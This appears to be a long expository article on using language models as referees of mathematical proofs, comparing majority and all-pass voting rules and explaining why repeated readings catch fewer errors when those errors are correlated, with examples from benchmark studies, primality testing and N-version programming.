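In the example, the odds that a proof is correct are 9 to 7 after four passes and one failure, and about 1 to 16 after three passes and two failures. If accepting a flawed proof is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best rule is to accept proofs with at least four passes. This rule makes about 36 mistakes per 1,000 proofs, compared with 43 for the all-pass rule and 148 for the majority rule. The all-pass rule becomes the best of the three once accepting a flawed proof is more than 9/7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If it is more than 27 times as bad, even five passes don't justify acceptance, and the system needs more readings or a better referee.

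The base rate can also change which rule is best. If accepting a wrong proof and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the majority rule becomes the best once more than about 64 per cent of the submitted proofs are correct. This is a reason for a system that handles both easy and hard problems to use different quotas for them, although that requires estimating each base rate first.

Counting votes equally makes sense if all readings come from the same model and prompt. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the optimal rule in a general setting for committees whose members differ in ability. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that if members report their honest opinions, a weighted vote is always optimal, with more weight given to members whose verdicts are more informative.

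### Where repetition comes with a guarantee

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic in randomised algorithms, where it yields proved guarantees. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large odd number n is prime. It writes n − 1 as an odd number d multiplied by a power of 2, picks a random base a below n, divides aᵈ by n and takes the remainder. It then repeatedly squares the remainder, divides by n and takes the new remainder. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. Any other result proves that n is composite (not prime).

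A composite number can pass the test by luck. Take n = 91, which is 7 × 13. Since 90 = 2 × 45, the test only needs the remainder when a⁴⁵ is divided by 91, where a is the base. Base 2 leaves 57, which shows that 91 is composite, but base 10 leaves 90, so the test fails to detect it. The test fails in this way for 18 of the 90 possible bases.

A theorem guarantees that, for every odd composite number other than 9, at most a quarter of the bases miss. As Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prime and Prejudice*, a composite number therefore passes t rounds with random bases with probability at most (1/4)ᵗ. For forty rounds, the limit is 2⁻⁸⁰. The one-quarter limit holds for each of these numbers, including the hardest ones, and every round draws a new base, so a miss in one round doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The test also never rejects a prime. In the terms used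 for referees, f is zero, so extra rounds add only computing time.

Some randomised algorithms can err in both directions, and a majority vote over repeated runs reduces their error too. If the chance of error is at most one third on every input, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand. The arithmetic is the same as Condorcet's, but here a mathematical proof establishes the bound for every input.

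Albrecht and colleagues also constructed 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, declared prime with probability 1/16, although its documentation gave an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰ for the default test. The number of rounds came from estimates for randomly drawn numbers, of the kind that Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) derived in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*. Most composite numbers fail far more often than the worst ones, so a few rounds are enough for a program that draws its own candidates at random, but not for one that tests numbers chosen by someone else.

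The arithmetic library GNU GMP always started its random-number generator from the same state, so the bases in its primality test depended only on the number being tested. Repeating the whole test would have repeated the same calculation. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite number that passed every time with up to 15 rounds, the recommended minimum.

Model referees can also have too little new randomness in each reading. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. Huang and Yang set it to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which strongly favors the most probable token at each step. Long outputs can still diverge, but a low temperature probably makes repeated readings of the same proof more alike.

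### Checking a prover that may be wrong

Interactive proofs extend this kind of guarantee to conversations. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions the prover can't predict. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an example with two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other.

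The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are different, the prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the labels, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the graphs are different therefore survives each round with probability one half, and 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million, however clever the prover is.

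Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this idea to a fallible person checking a language model's claim. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If there are 20 requirements and at least one fails, each check has at least a 1/20 chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model answers. A faulty schedule therefore has a less than 5 per cent chance of passing 59 checks.

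That figure assumes a perfect organiser. If the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, the number of checks rises only to 60. But the organiser could mistakenly reject a good schedule at any check, so the guaranteed probability of accepting one falls to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, even if the model answers every question adequately. This is the same trade-off as under the all-pass rule.

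The theorem in Zhang and colleagues requires the chance that the checker passes a false claim to stay below a known limit in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, but the rounds don't have to be independent. They would accept a language model as the checker only if such a limit held against every prover strategy, because a prover could exploit the checker's systematic weaknesses. They also ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model as the checker. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

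### Why an average miss rate is not a bound

A miss rate of 30 per cent is an average over many flawed proofs, and individual proofs may have very different rates. For a fixed proof, model and prompt, separate calls with fresh randomness are independent. If one reading misses the errors in a particular proof with probability r, five readings all miss them with probability r⁵. The calculation with q⁵ also assumes that r is the same for every flawed proof.

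The table shows four ways for the miss rate to average 30 per cent, with f = 0.1 for every correct proof and p = 0.1 as before.

| Miss rates of individual flawed proofs | Flawed proofs that pass all five readings | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every proof | 0.24% | 96% |
| 50% for half of them, 10% for the other half | 1.6% | 81% |
| 90% for a fifth of them, 15% for the rest | 11.8% | 36% |
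| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% | 18% |

The first row is the most favourable case because the average of the individual rates' fifth powers is never less than the fifth power of their average, and the gap grows as the rates spread out. In the last row, an accepted proof is less likely to be correct after five readings (18 per cent) than after one (25 per cent). The first reading catches every flawed proof the referee can catch, so the other four can only remove correct ones.

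In the third row, a flawed proof that has passed four readings has about a 90 per cent chance of passing the fifth, because it is almost certainly one of the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues have to control this dependence on earlier rounds. Taking a majority vote over more readings doesn't solve the problem either, because the vote will still tend to accept the 20 per cent of flawed proofs that the referee usually gets wrong.

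Philosophers have found the same difficulty in Condorcet's theorem. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of its conditions, that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. A model's repeated readings of a fixed proof are independent, but on some proofs the referee is wrong more often than right. Averaging over proofs makes the referee look competent, but the readings are no longer independent, because each verdict gives information about how hard the proof is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even mathematicians voting on a conjecture can be misled together, although logic fully determines the answer.

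A test that gives each proof one reading measures a miss rate of 30 per cent in all four rows, so telling them apart requires several readings of the same flawed proofs.

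## Does repeating the check work in practice?

On graded proofs, repeated readings catch more errors than a single reading, though far fewer than they would if the readings were independent. The benefit depends on how a system combines the verdicts. A majority vote catches hardly more errors than a single reading. Accepting a proof only when every reading passes it catches many more, but also rejects more correct proofs.

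### Why majority voting changes so little

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, by Yanxing Huang, Zihan Tang and colleagues, compares the all-pass and majority rules on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. A proof counted as correct only if it had earned all seven points. The temperature was 1.0, so readings of the same proof could differ. Each rule was scored by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, which is high only if both shares are high. As the number of readings grew, the score rose steadily under the all-pass rule and hardly changed under the majority rule. Huang, Tang and colleagues therefore left majority voting out of their later experiments.

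They attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding errors, since any one reading is likely to miss them. Suppose a proof contains an error that a single reading has a 20 per cent chance of detecting. With five readings, the majority rule rejects the proof only if at least three detect the error, which happens about 6 per cent of the time, so the vote does worse than a single reading. Under the all-pass rule, the five readings reject the proof 67 per cent of the time.

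Majority voting helps with an error that most readings notice. If four readings in five notice it, a majority of five raises detection from 80 to 94 per cent, but if only one in five notices it, detection falls from 20 to 6 per cent. In a collection with equal numbers of both kinds of error, these changes cancel, so one reading and a majority of five would each catch half of the flawed proofs. A rule that accepts a proof only if all five readings pass it would catch about 84 per cent. Majority voting can therefore leave the overall score unchanged while considerably changing the chance of catching the error in a particular proof.

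Taking a majority vote over repeated checks can make accepted answers less reliable than a single check would. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40 per cent of the answers are correct. Nine in ten of the correct answers pass every call, and the rest never pass. Of the wrong answers, 40 per cent pass one call in twenty and 60 per cent pass three calls in four. After a single call, 56 per cent of accepted answers are correct. After a majority vote over very many calls, only 50 per cent are, because every wrong answer that passes most calls is now accepted. Requiring five passes out of five would instead give about 81 per cent.

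Two other studies also found little benefit from majority voting. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes from a pool of 32 readings by the smaller GPT-OSS model on whether each proof step was correct, and found no meaningful improvement. Longer reasoning in a single reading raised the same model's balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so one careful reading works better than many hurried ones. The majority rule probably also limited the benefit of repetition. When Huang, Tang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whole proofs, repeated readings under the all-pass rule improved the score more per token than longer reasoning did.

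Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking a majority vote over five readings did not fix this, and neither did giving the model a reference solution. In other tests, they noticed that a model often found the mistake in at least one of its readings. A majority vote discards that finding when most of the readings miss the mistake.

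### Whole proofs, pieces and halves

Huang, Tang and colleagues tested three ways of using the readings, all under the all-pass rule. The simple variant checks the whole proof repeatedly. The vertical variant cuts the proof into chunks with a maximum number of lines and runs one reading per chunk, with instructions to look closely at that part. Together these readings cover the proof only once, but they devote as much effort to the easy passages as to the hard ones.

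The progressive variant first checks the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half, then each quarter, and so on down to a minimum size. It stops checking a proof once it finds an error, so obvious mistakes usually take few readings to catch. Three rounds require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 readings.

The researchers tested the three variants on the IMO-GradingBench sample, Hard2Verify, and QiuZhen-Bench, their own collection of problems from university competitions and doctoral qualifying examinations. All three variants improved with more computation, and the progressive one performed best for the computation it used on every collection. The QiuZhen-Bench result is weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the score measures agreement with GPT-5.

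On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, one ordinary reading by GPT-5 mini accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct proofs and, judging from its balanced F1, rejected about 66 per cent of the flawed ones. The progressive check, with up to seven readings, caught more of the flawed proofs (81.6 per cent) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (85.0 per cent). A pass from the ordinary reading multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 2.7, and a pass from the progressive check by 4.6. Passes from seven independent readings, each as accurate as the ordinary one, would multiply the odds by about a thousand.

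Cutting a proof into pieces can also make a referee reject many correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had the larger GPT-OSS model divide proofs into steps and judge each highlighted step, and accepted a proof only if every step passed. Compared with judging the whole proof, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74 to 89 per cent, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 79 to 36 per cent. The more steps a proof has, the more chances the referee has to raise a false objection. For example, if a correct proof has twenty steps and each carries an independent 5 per cent chance of a false objection, it has only a 36 per cent chance of passing. The progressive variant limits this risk by capping the number of readings.

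Huang, Tang and colleagues also put their checks into a loop that revises rejected proofs, like Huang and Yang's. They ran Gemini 3 Pro on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad and marked the final solutions by hand. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without the loop, 17 with twelve whole-proof readings per round, and 22 with the progressive check. None of the six final solutions from the twelve-reading loop earned full marks. The progressive loop used about a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve-reading loop, but nearly eight times as many as the unaided model. These totals are weak evidence about the size of the gain because they come from only six problems, and on one of them both loops scored two points less than the unaided model.

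### Which rejected proofs were really correct?

Any measure of how often the all-pass rule rejects correct proofs assumes that the human grades are right. To test this, Huang, Tang and colleagues read a sample of the progressive check's apparent false rejections on IMO-GradingBench. They classed an objection as critical if it identified a serious error that the graders had missed or a skipped step that was hard to fill in, minor if it concerned a typo or an easily repaired slip, and baseless otherwise.

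| Referee | Rejections reviewed | Critical | Minor | Baseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the rejections that appeared false were correct. If the sample for GPT-5 mini is representative, its actual false-rejection rate under the progressive check was around 8 per cent, or about 3 per cent if rejections for minor slips also count as justified. The small Qwen model, by contrast, made real mistakes in 18 of 20 cases, and weaker models generally rejected more correct proofs as the number of readings increased. Strict rules therefore suit referees whose objections are usually sound.

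The review was not independent, because the people who classified the objections had designed the method. But another team also found mistakes in expert labels. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and moved five of the 42 proofs labelled correct to the flawed group. A human expert confirmed the changes.

One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof included the claim that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle, and the rest of the proof relied on it. The claim is false. A square can be divided into a rectangle filling the top half and two smaller squares filling the bottom half. No three of these pieces share a corner, but the cut between the small squares stops at the centre of the large one. The annotators had marked every step of the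 proof as correct, so some of GPT-5's six rejections among the original 42 proofs may have been justified.

### Systems that reject on one objection

Some research systems had adopted the all-pass rule before anyone measured it carefully. *AI Mathematician* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent proposes lemmas and proofs, another reviews them, and a third repairs them. The reviewer reads each proof several times in parallel and rejects it if any review is negative. Liu and colleagues justify this rule by analogy with peer review, where they say a proof "must convincingly satisfy all reviewers". Three of these researchers later worked on the pessimistic verification study.

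Each review has to explain its objections so that the repairing agent can act on them. A proof that keeps failing is eventually discarded, while one that passes becomes a lemma that later proofs may build on. A missed error can therefore spread to those proofs, which is a practical reason for strictness that the analogy with journals leaves out.

Liu and colleagues report that the rule notably improved the output, but they give no figures for its effect. They tried the system on four research problems and found flaws in the results. One task was to design a quantum algorithm for a standard equation in option pricing and work out its computational complexity. The overall approach was correct, but the complexity analysis was vague and contained errors, even though the reviewer had passed every lemma in it.

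The all-pass rule counts verdicts, although a single rejection is enough to fail a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses the objections themselves. The system collects several independent reviews of the complete proof and merges objections that make the same point. It rejects the proof if there is a single concrete, fatal defect, however many reviews approve it. General statements that the proof looks sound do not cancel a specific objection. The final report links each defect to a section or claim, so the system can repair that part or, if the whole strategy has failed, look for a new one.

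Merging reviews can lose an objection. In Lin and colleagues' configuration for this stage, sixteen reviews feed into eight intermediate reports, each of which draws five reviews at random. The eight reports feed into five in the same way, and the last step combines all five. Each review enters two or three of the first reports on average, but has about a 5 per cent chance of entering none. If only one review contains the fatal objection, the objection therefore has about that chance of never reaching the final verdict, even if every merge preserves the objections it receives.

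Lin and colleagues do count votes when the task is to choose between two proofs. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, they ran the system separately with two Gemini models to get two proofs of each theorem. The smaller model then wrote eight critiques of the larger model's proof. They submitted the larger model's proof if at least five critiques judged it correct, and the smaller model's proof otherwise. An automatic grader with access to the published proof marked 71 per cent of the chosen proofs correct, compared with 54 and 55 per cent for the separate runs. A threshold near the middle makes sense here because the system has to submit one of the two proofs. If it rejects a correct proof because of unjustified objections, the other proof may also be correct, whereas an acceptance test would leave it with no proof.

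Mahdavi and colleagues also had GPT-OSS compare several of its own judgements of the same proof and select the best one. They did this five times and took the majority verdict. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 46 to 54 per cent, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 99 to 91 per cent. The stricter marking prompt from the Huang and Yang pipeline had a much larger effect under plain majority voting. With that prompt, 94 per cent of accepted proofs were correct, but the system accepted only 45 per cent of correct proofs.

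Strict rules are also sensitive to technical failures. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system for working on an open problem about error-correcting codes. The system accepted a proof only if three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all approved it, and it treated a failed call or an unreadable answer as a rejection. Proofs reached this stage twelve times. In ten of those cases the Anthropic model returned no usable verdict, so the proof could not be accepted whatever the other two models concluded. The system's output did not distinguish these cases from unanimous rejections on the merits.

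Even a low rate of failed calls matters when a proof must pass many checks. If 2 per cent of calls fail and each failure counts as a rejection, a rule requiring sixteen passes will reject 28 per cent of correct proofs for technical reasons alone. Xu and colleagues suggest recording an abstention separately from a rejection and alerting the operator. A system could also repeat the failed call.

Their panel also showed the value of a second opinion. In three of the twelve cases, the Google model approved a proof that claimed to settle the open problem, and the OpenAI model rejected it. If the Google model had been the only referee, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined those proofs, so it is not certain that the rejections were right. Unanimity was not essential, because neither of the other two models approved any proof and a majority vote would also have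 blocked all three.

A rule that rejects an output after a small number of objections falls between the majority and all-pass rules. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tried this outside mathematics in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using several models to judge whether outputs were valid. Rejecting an output once it had four votes against it caught 30.9 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2 per cent for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid ones. The rule counts only votes cast against an output, so a missing answer could not cause a rejection. Most invalid outputs still got through, which the researchers attribute to biases in the individual models.

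### Sixty-four readings under a limit on false rejections

Under the all-pass rule, extra readings reject more flawed proofs but also more correct ones, so Barkallah and colleagues report results for a range of reading counts. Nie, Ye and colleagues instead ask what share of flawed proofs a referee can reject if it may reject at most 5 per cent of the correct ones. This suits problems where correct proofs are rare and an expert will read whatever passes.

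Their baseline checks each proof 16 times and rejects it if the number of rejections reaches a threshold, which they set as low as the 5 per cent limit allows. They tested it on three collections. The Putnam collection, from a competition for North American undergraduates, has 50 official solutions and 58 flawed solutions written by models. The relabelled Hard2Verify has 37 correct and 163 flawed proofs. The third has 35 correct and 59 flawed solutions to First Proof research problems. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected under each rule. "Over the limit" means that the rule rejected too many correct proofs to qualify.

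| When the system rejects a proof | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, and it rejects | Over the limit | 54.4% | Over the limit |
| Any of 16 readings rejects (all-pass rule) | Over the limit | Over the limit in nearly every trial | Over the limit |
| All 16 readings reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Rejections reach the best threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |

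Even with the best threshold, more than 60 per cent of the flawed Putnam and First Proof solutions passed. No other rule that only counts these votes, including the majority rule, could do better within the limit. If one in ten submitted proofs were correct, an expert would have to read about seven passed proofs to find each correct one, compared with ten without a referee.

More readings did not improve these results. In a separate run that used each proof's recorded verdicts in order, the share of flawed Putnam solutions rejected fell from 41.4 per cent at 16 readings to 39.7 per cent at 64. On First Proof, the share stayed at 35.6 per cent. Most of the curves levelled off within the first few dozen readings. Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar plateau at around 32 readings in the different task of choosing the best of several proofs by average score.

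When a model reads the same proof repeatedly with the same prompt, the share of readings that end in rejection is an estimate of the probability that the model, given that prompt, will reject the proof. If that probability is 50 per cent, the estimate is typically off by about 12 percentage points with 16 readings and about 6 with 64. More readings make the estimate more precise, but they do not change the probability itself.

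Repeating the check does not help when the referee rejects a correct proof more often than a flawed one. Suppose it rejects a terse but correct proof in 60 per cent of readings and a flawed proof in 30 per cent. A few readings might rank the two correctly by chance, but 64 readings almost never will. Any threshold low enough to reject the flawed proof will then reject the correct one too. More readings help only when the two rejection rates are close but already in the right order. Changing the order requires a different model, prompt or task. Nie, Ye and colleagues, for example, propose judging one stated objection at a time.

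The all-pass rule has the same limits. It sets the threshold at one rejection, so adding readings makes it stricter. A proof has an even chance of passing five readings if each has a 13 per cent chance of rejecting it, and an even chance of passing 16 if each has about a 4 per cent chance. The rule did well on IMO-GradingBench because GPT-5 mini was initially too lenient. Its miss rate was about four times its false-rejection rate, so greater strictness improved the balance. GPT-OSS-120B rejected too many correct proofs for the rule to stay within a 5 per cent limit.

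The exact percentages are uncertain because the collections are small. A 5 per cent limit on false rejections allows two among the 50 correct Putnam solutions and only one among the 35 correct First Proof solutions. One or two correct proofs that the model repeatedly rejects can therefore determine the threshold for the whole collection. The model rejected at least one official Putnam solution in all 16 readings, so if no false rejections were allowed, voting could not reject any flawed Putnam solution. Official solutions tend to be concise, which may explain some of the model's objections.

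Nie, Ye and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the results, which a working system can't do. In a more realistic test, they set it using 100 other correct Putnam solutions, with a margin for sampling error. At least two of those 100 were rejected in all 16 checks, so a 5 per cent limit put the threshold above 16 rejections and the system rejected nothing. A 10 per cent limit put the threshold at 15 rejections, which caught 17 of the 58 flawed solutions and wrongly rejected one of the 50 correct ones.

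The all-pass rule did much better with GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, where it was both the strictest rule and the best one. With sixteen readings, it rejected none of the 37 correct proofs and 82.9 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with 66.3 per cent of the flawed ones for a single reading. About one in six flawed proofs passed all sixteen readings, whereas fewer than one in ten million would have passed if the readings had been independent, each with a miss rate of about 34 per cent.

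## Why do some errors survive every reading?

Each of GPT-5 mini's sixteen readings used new random numbers, but the model, prompt and proof stayed the same. If the model tends to repeat flawed reasoning instead of testing it, or to fill a gap without detecting it, it will probably do so again on the next reading.

### Giving each error its own miss rate

Suppose that every flawed proof contains a single error. Three quarters of the errors are easy to find and have a miss rate of 10 per cent. The remaining quarter are hard, with a miss rate of 90 per cent. The average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, as in the earlier example, but the chance that a flawed proof passes five readings is now

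0.75 × 0.1⁵ + 0.25 × 0.9⁵ = 0.148,

or 14.8 per cent, compared with 0.24 per cent when every error has a miss rate of 30 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the hard errors. After twelve readings, about 7 per cent of flawed proofs still pass.

The table keeps the other two assumptions of the earlier example, a false-rejection rate of 10 per cent and one correct proof in ten.

| Readings, all of them passes | Flawed proofs that pass | Correct proofs that pass | Chance that an accepted proof is correct | Same chance if every error had a 30% miss rate |
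|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 81% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 59% | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 7.1% | 28% | 31% | over 99.9% |

From the second reading on, repetition barely raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct. By then nearly all the remaining flawed proofs have hard errors, and such proofs pass each reading 90 per cent of the time, as often as correct proofs do. Going from five readings to twelve discards about half of the remaining proofs, whether flawed or correct. If the false-rejection rate were 5 per cent instead of 10, each further reading would raise the odds that an accepted proof is correct, but only by a factor of about 1.06.

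The miss rates that Nie, Ye and colleagues measured for GPT-5 mini fit this picture. The model missed the error in 34 per cent of flawed proofs after one reading and in 17 per cent after sixteen. A referee would produce the same rates if it could never find the error in 17 per cent of the flawed proofs and missed it in a fifth of its readings of the rest. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them need a sizeable group of errors that the model almost never finds.

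*AdvancedMathBench* reports a second measurement, in which a specially trained referee rejected 77.0 per cent of flawed proofs in a single reading and 85.0 per cent when a proof had to pass eight readings. If the readings had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, but 15 in 100 did. The eight readings together caught only as many flawed proofs as about 1.3 independent readings would have.

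In the same test, false objections also repeated. Requiring a proof to pass all eight readings instead of one lowered the share of correct proofs accepted only from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent. If the readings had been independent, the share would have fallen to 19 per cent. The referee evidently rejected some correct proofs nearly every time and the others hardly ever. The all-pass rule therefore loses far fewer correct proofs than it would if readings were independent, but it also catches far fewer errors. The test had only 94 proofs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error can't account for gaps of this size.

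### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. Write 1 for a reading that errs and 0 for one that doesn't, and let v be the variance of a single reading. The average of k independent readings has variance v/k. If each pair of readings has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). Setting this equal to v/n gives the number n of independent readings whose average would be equally precise:

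n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r = 0, every reading counts in full, and if r = 1, any number of readings counts as one. n never exceeds 1/r, however large k becomes.

In the mixed model above, the individual miss rates have a variance of 0.12, and the outcome of a single reading of a random flawed proof has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The correlation between readings is the ratio of these variances, 0.57. Five readings therefore count as 1.5 effective votes, twelve count as 1.6, and no number of readings counts for more than 1.75. The formula describes averages, so it suits majority votes and mean scores better than the all-pass rule. Under the all-pass rule, going from five readings to twelve halves the share of flawed proofs that pass, even though it adds only about 0.1 effective votes.

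Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models were tested on natural language inference rather than proof checking. Given two sentences, a judge had to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. On a sample of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6.

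All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The majority answer was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases.

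The figure of 2.18 doesn't apply to proofs. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and the "correct" answer to such an item is a majority opinion, while an invalid inference is invalid whatever the graders think. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, and changing the wording or temperature made almost no difference.

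### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability multiplied the versions' failure rates, just as the calculation for independent referees multiplies their miss rates.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared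 the results with those of a trusted program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle they form was zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Model referees overlook this kind of missing case in proofs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities,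 so using two universities didn't help. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may give less reliability than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misstating it. They advised against relying on chance to make the versions different. They pointed out that hardware engineers look for the ways in which duplicated parts can fail together and change the design accordingly.

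### Twelve prompts instead of one

The easiest part of a model referee to change is its prompt. Naik and colleagues looked for a set of prompts that would catch errors the others missed, using 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 mini, which could see a reference solution and the marking rubric, first described the error in each flawed proof, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts, trying to ensure that at least one would lead the referee, GPT-OSS-120B, to the described error in each flawed proof. A separate call compared the referee's explanation with the description, so rejecting a proof for the wrong reason didn't count.

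The search ended with twelve prompts that together found all but three of the 140 errors, though the paper's introduction gives the number missed as five. No single prompt came close to that total, and the strictest, which tells the model to presume that the proof is wrong, found 108. Another prompt asks the model to list every lemma and try to disprove it with a small counterexample. This prompt and the one for a generally strict grader led to different verdicts on 51 per cent of the problems.

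Models often fill a gap in a proof without reporting it, so one prompt asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if any real repair was necessary. The earlier proof that n³ − n is divisible by 3 omits the numbers 3k + 2. Under this prompt, a referee that supplied the missing case would have to report it.

The result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can recognise most of the errors it misses under an ordinary prompt. But the result overstates how well the twelve prompts would work on new proofs, because the agent kept revising the prompts on these same 140 proofs. The prompts also worked better for some models than others. The smaller GPT-OSS model found 137 of the errors with them, while the smaller Qwen3.5 model found only 90.

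Catching errors this way also rejects many correct proofs. On the full IMO-GradingBench, individual prompts rejected up to 37.3 per cent of the correct proofs, so a rule that rejected a proof whenever any of the twelve did would reject at least that many. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for the best balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble makes twelve calls, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts that check, for instance, each theorem's conditions or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls pass it.

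With this ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B's miss rate and false-rejection rate on IMO-GradingBench were both 14 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.5 model's balanced accuracy on another collection, ProofBench, rose from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, although the agent had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B.

Part of any such gain could come from making twelve calls, regardless of the prompts. To test this, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt twelve times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards. The repeated prompt was still less accurate and less consistent than the ensemble. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. The benefit therefore came from separate readings with different tasks.

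The threshold cancels some of the gain from the first search. A proof passes if eight of the twelve calls approve it, so an error that only four calls notice gets through.

### Checking a proof in self-contained blocks

Another remedy is to rewrite the proof before the referee reads it. Barkallah and colleagues do this with pseudo-formalization, which borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The rewritten proof also records which blocks rely on which, and these dependencies must not be circular. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct discrepancies.

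The referee then reads one block per call. It sees the block's premises, argument and conclusion, and the statements of any earlier results the block uses, which it assumes are true. If every block is sound, the whole proof is sound. A final call reviews the objections, decides which are serious, and gives the verdict. The system repeats the process several times and applies the all-pass rule to the runs.

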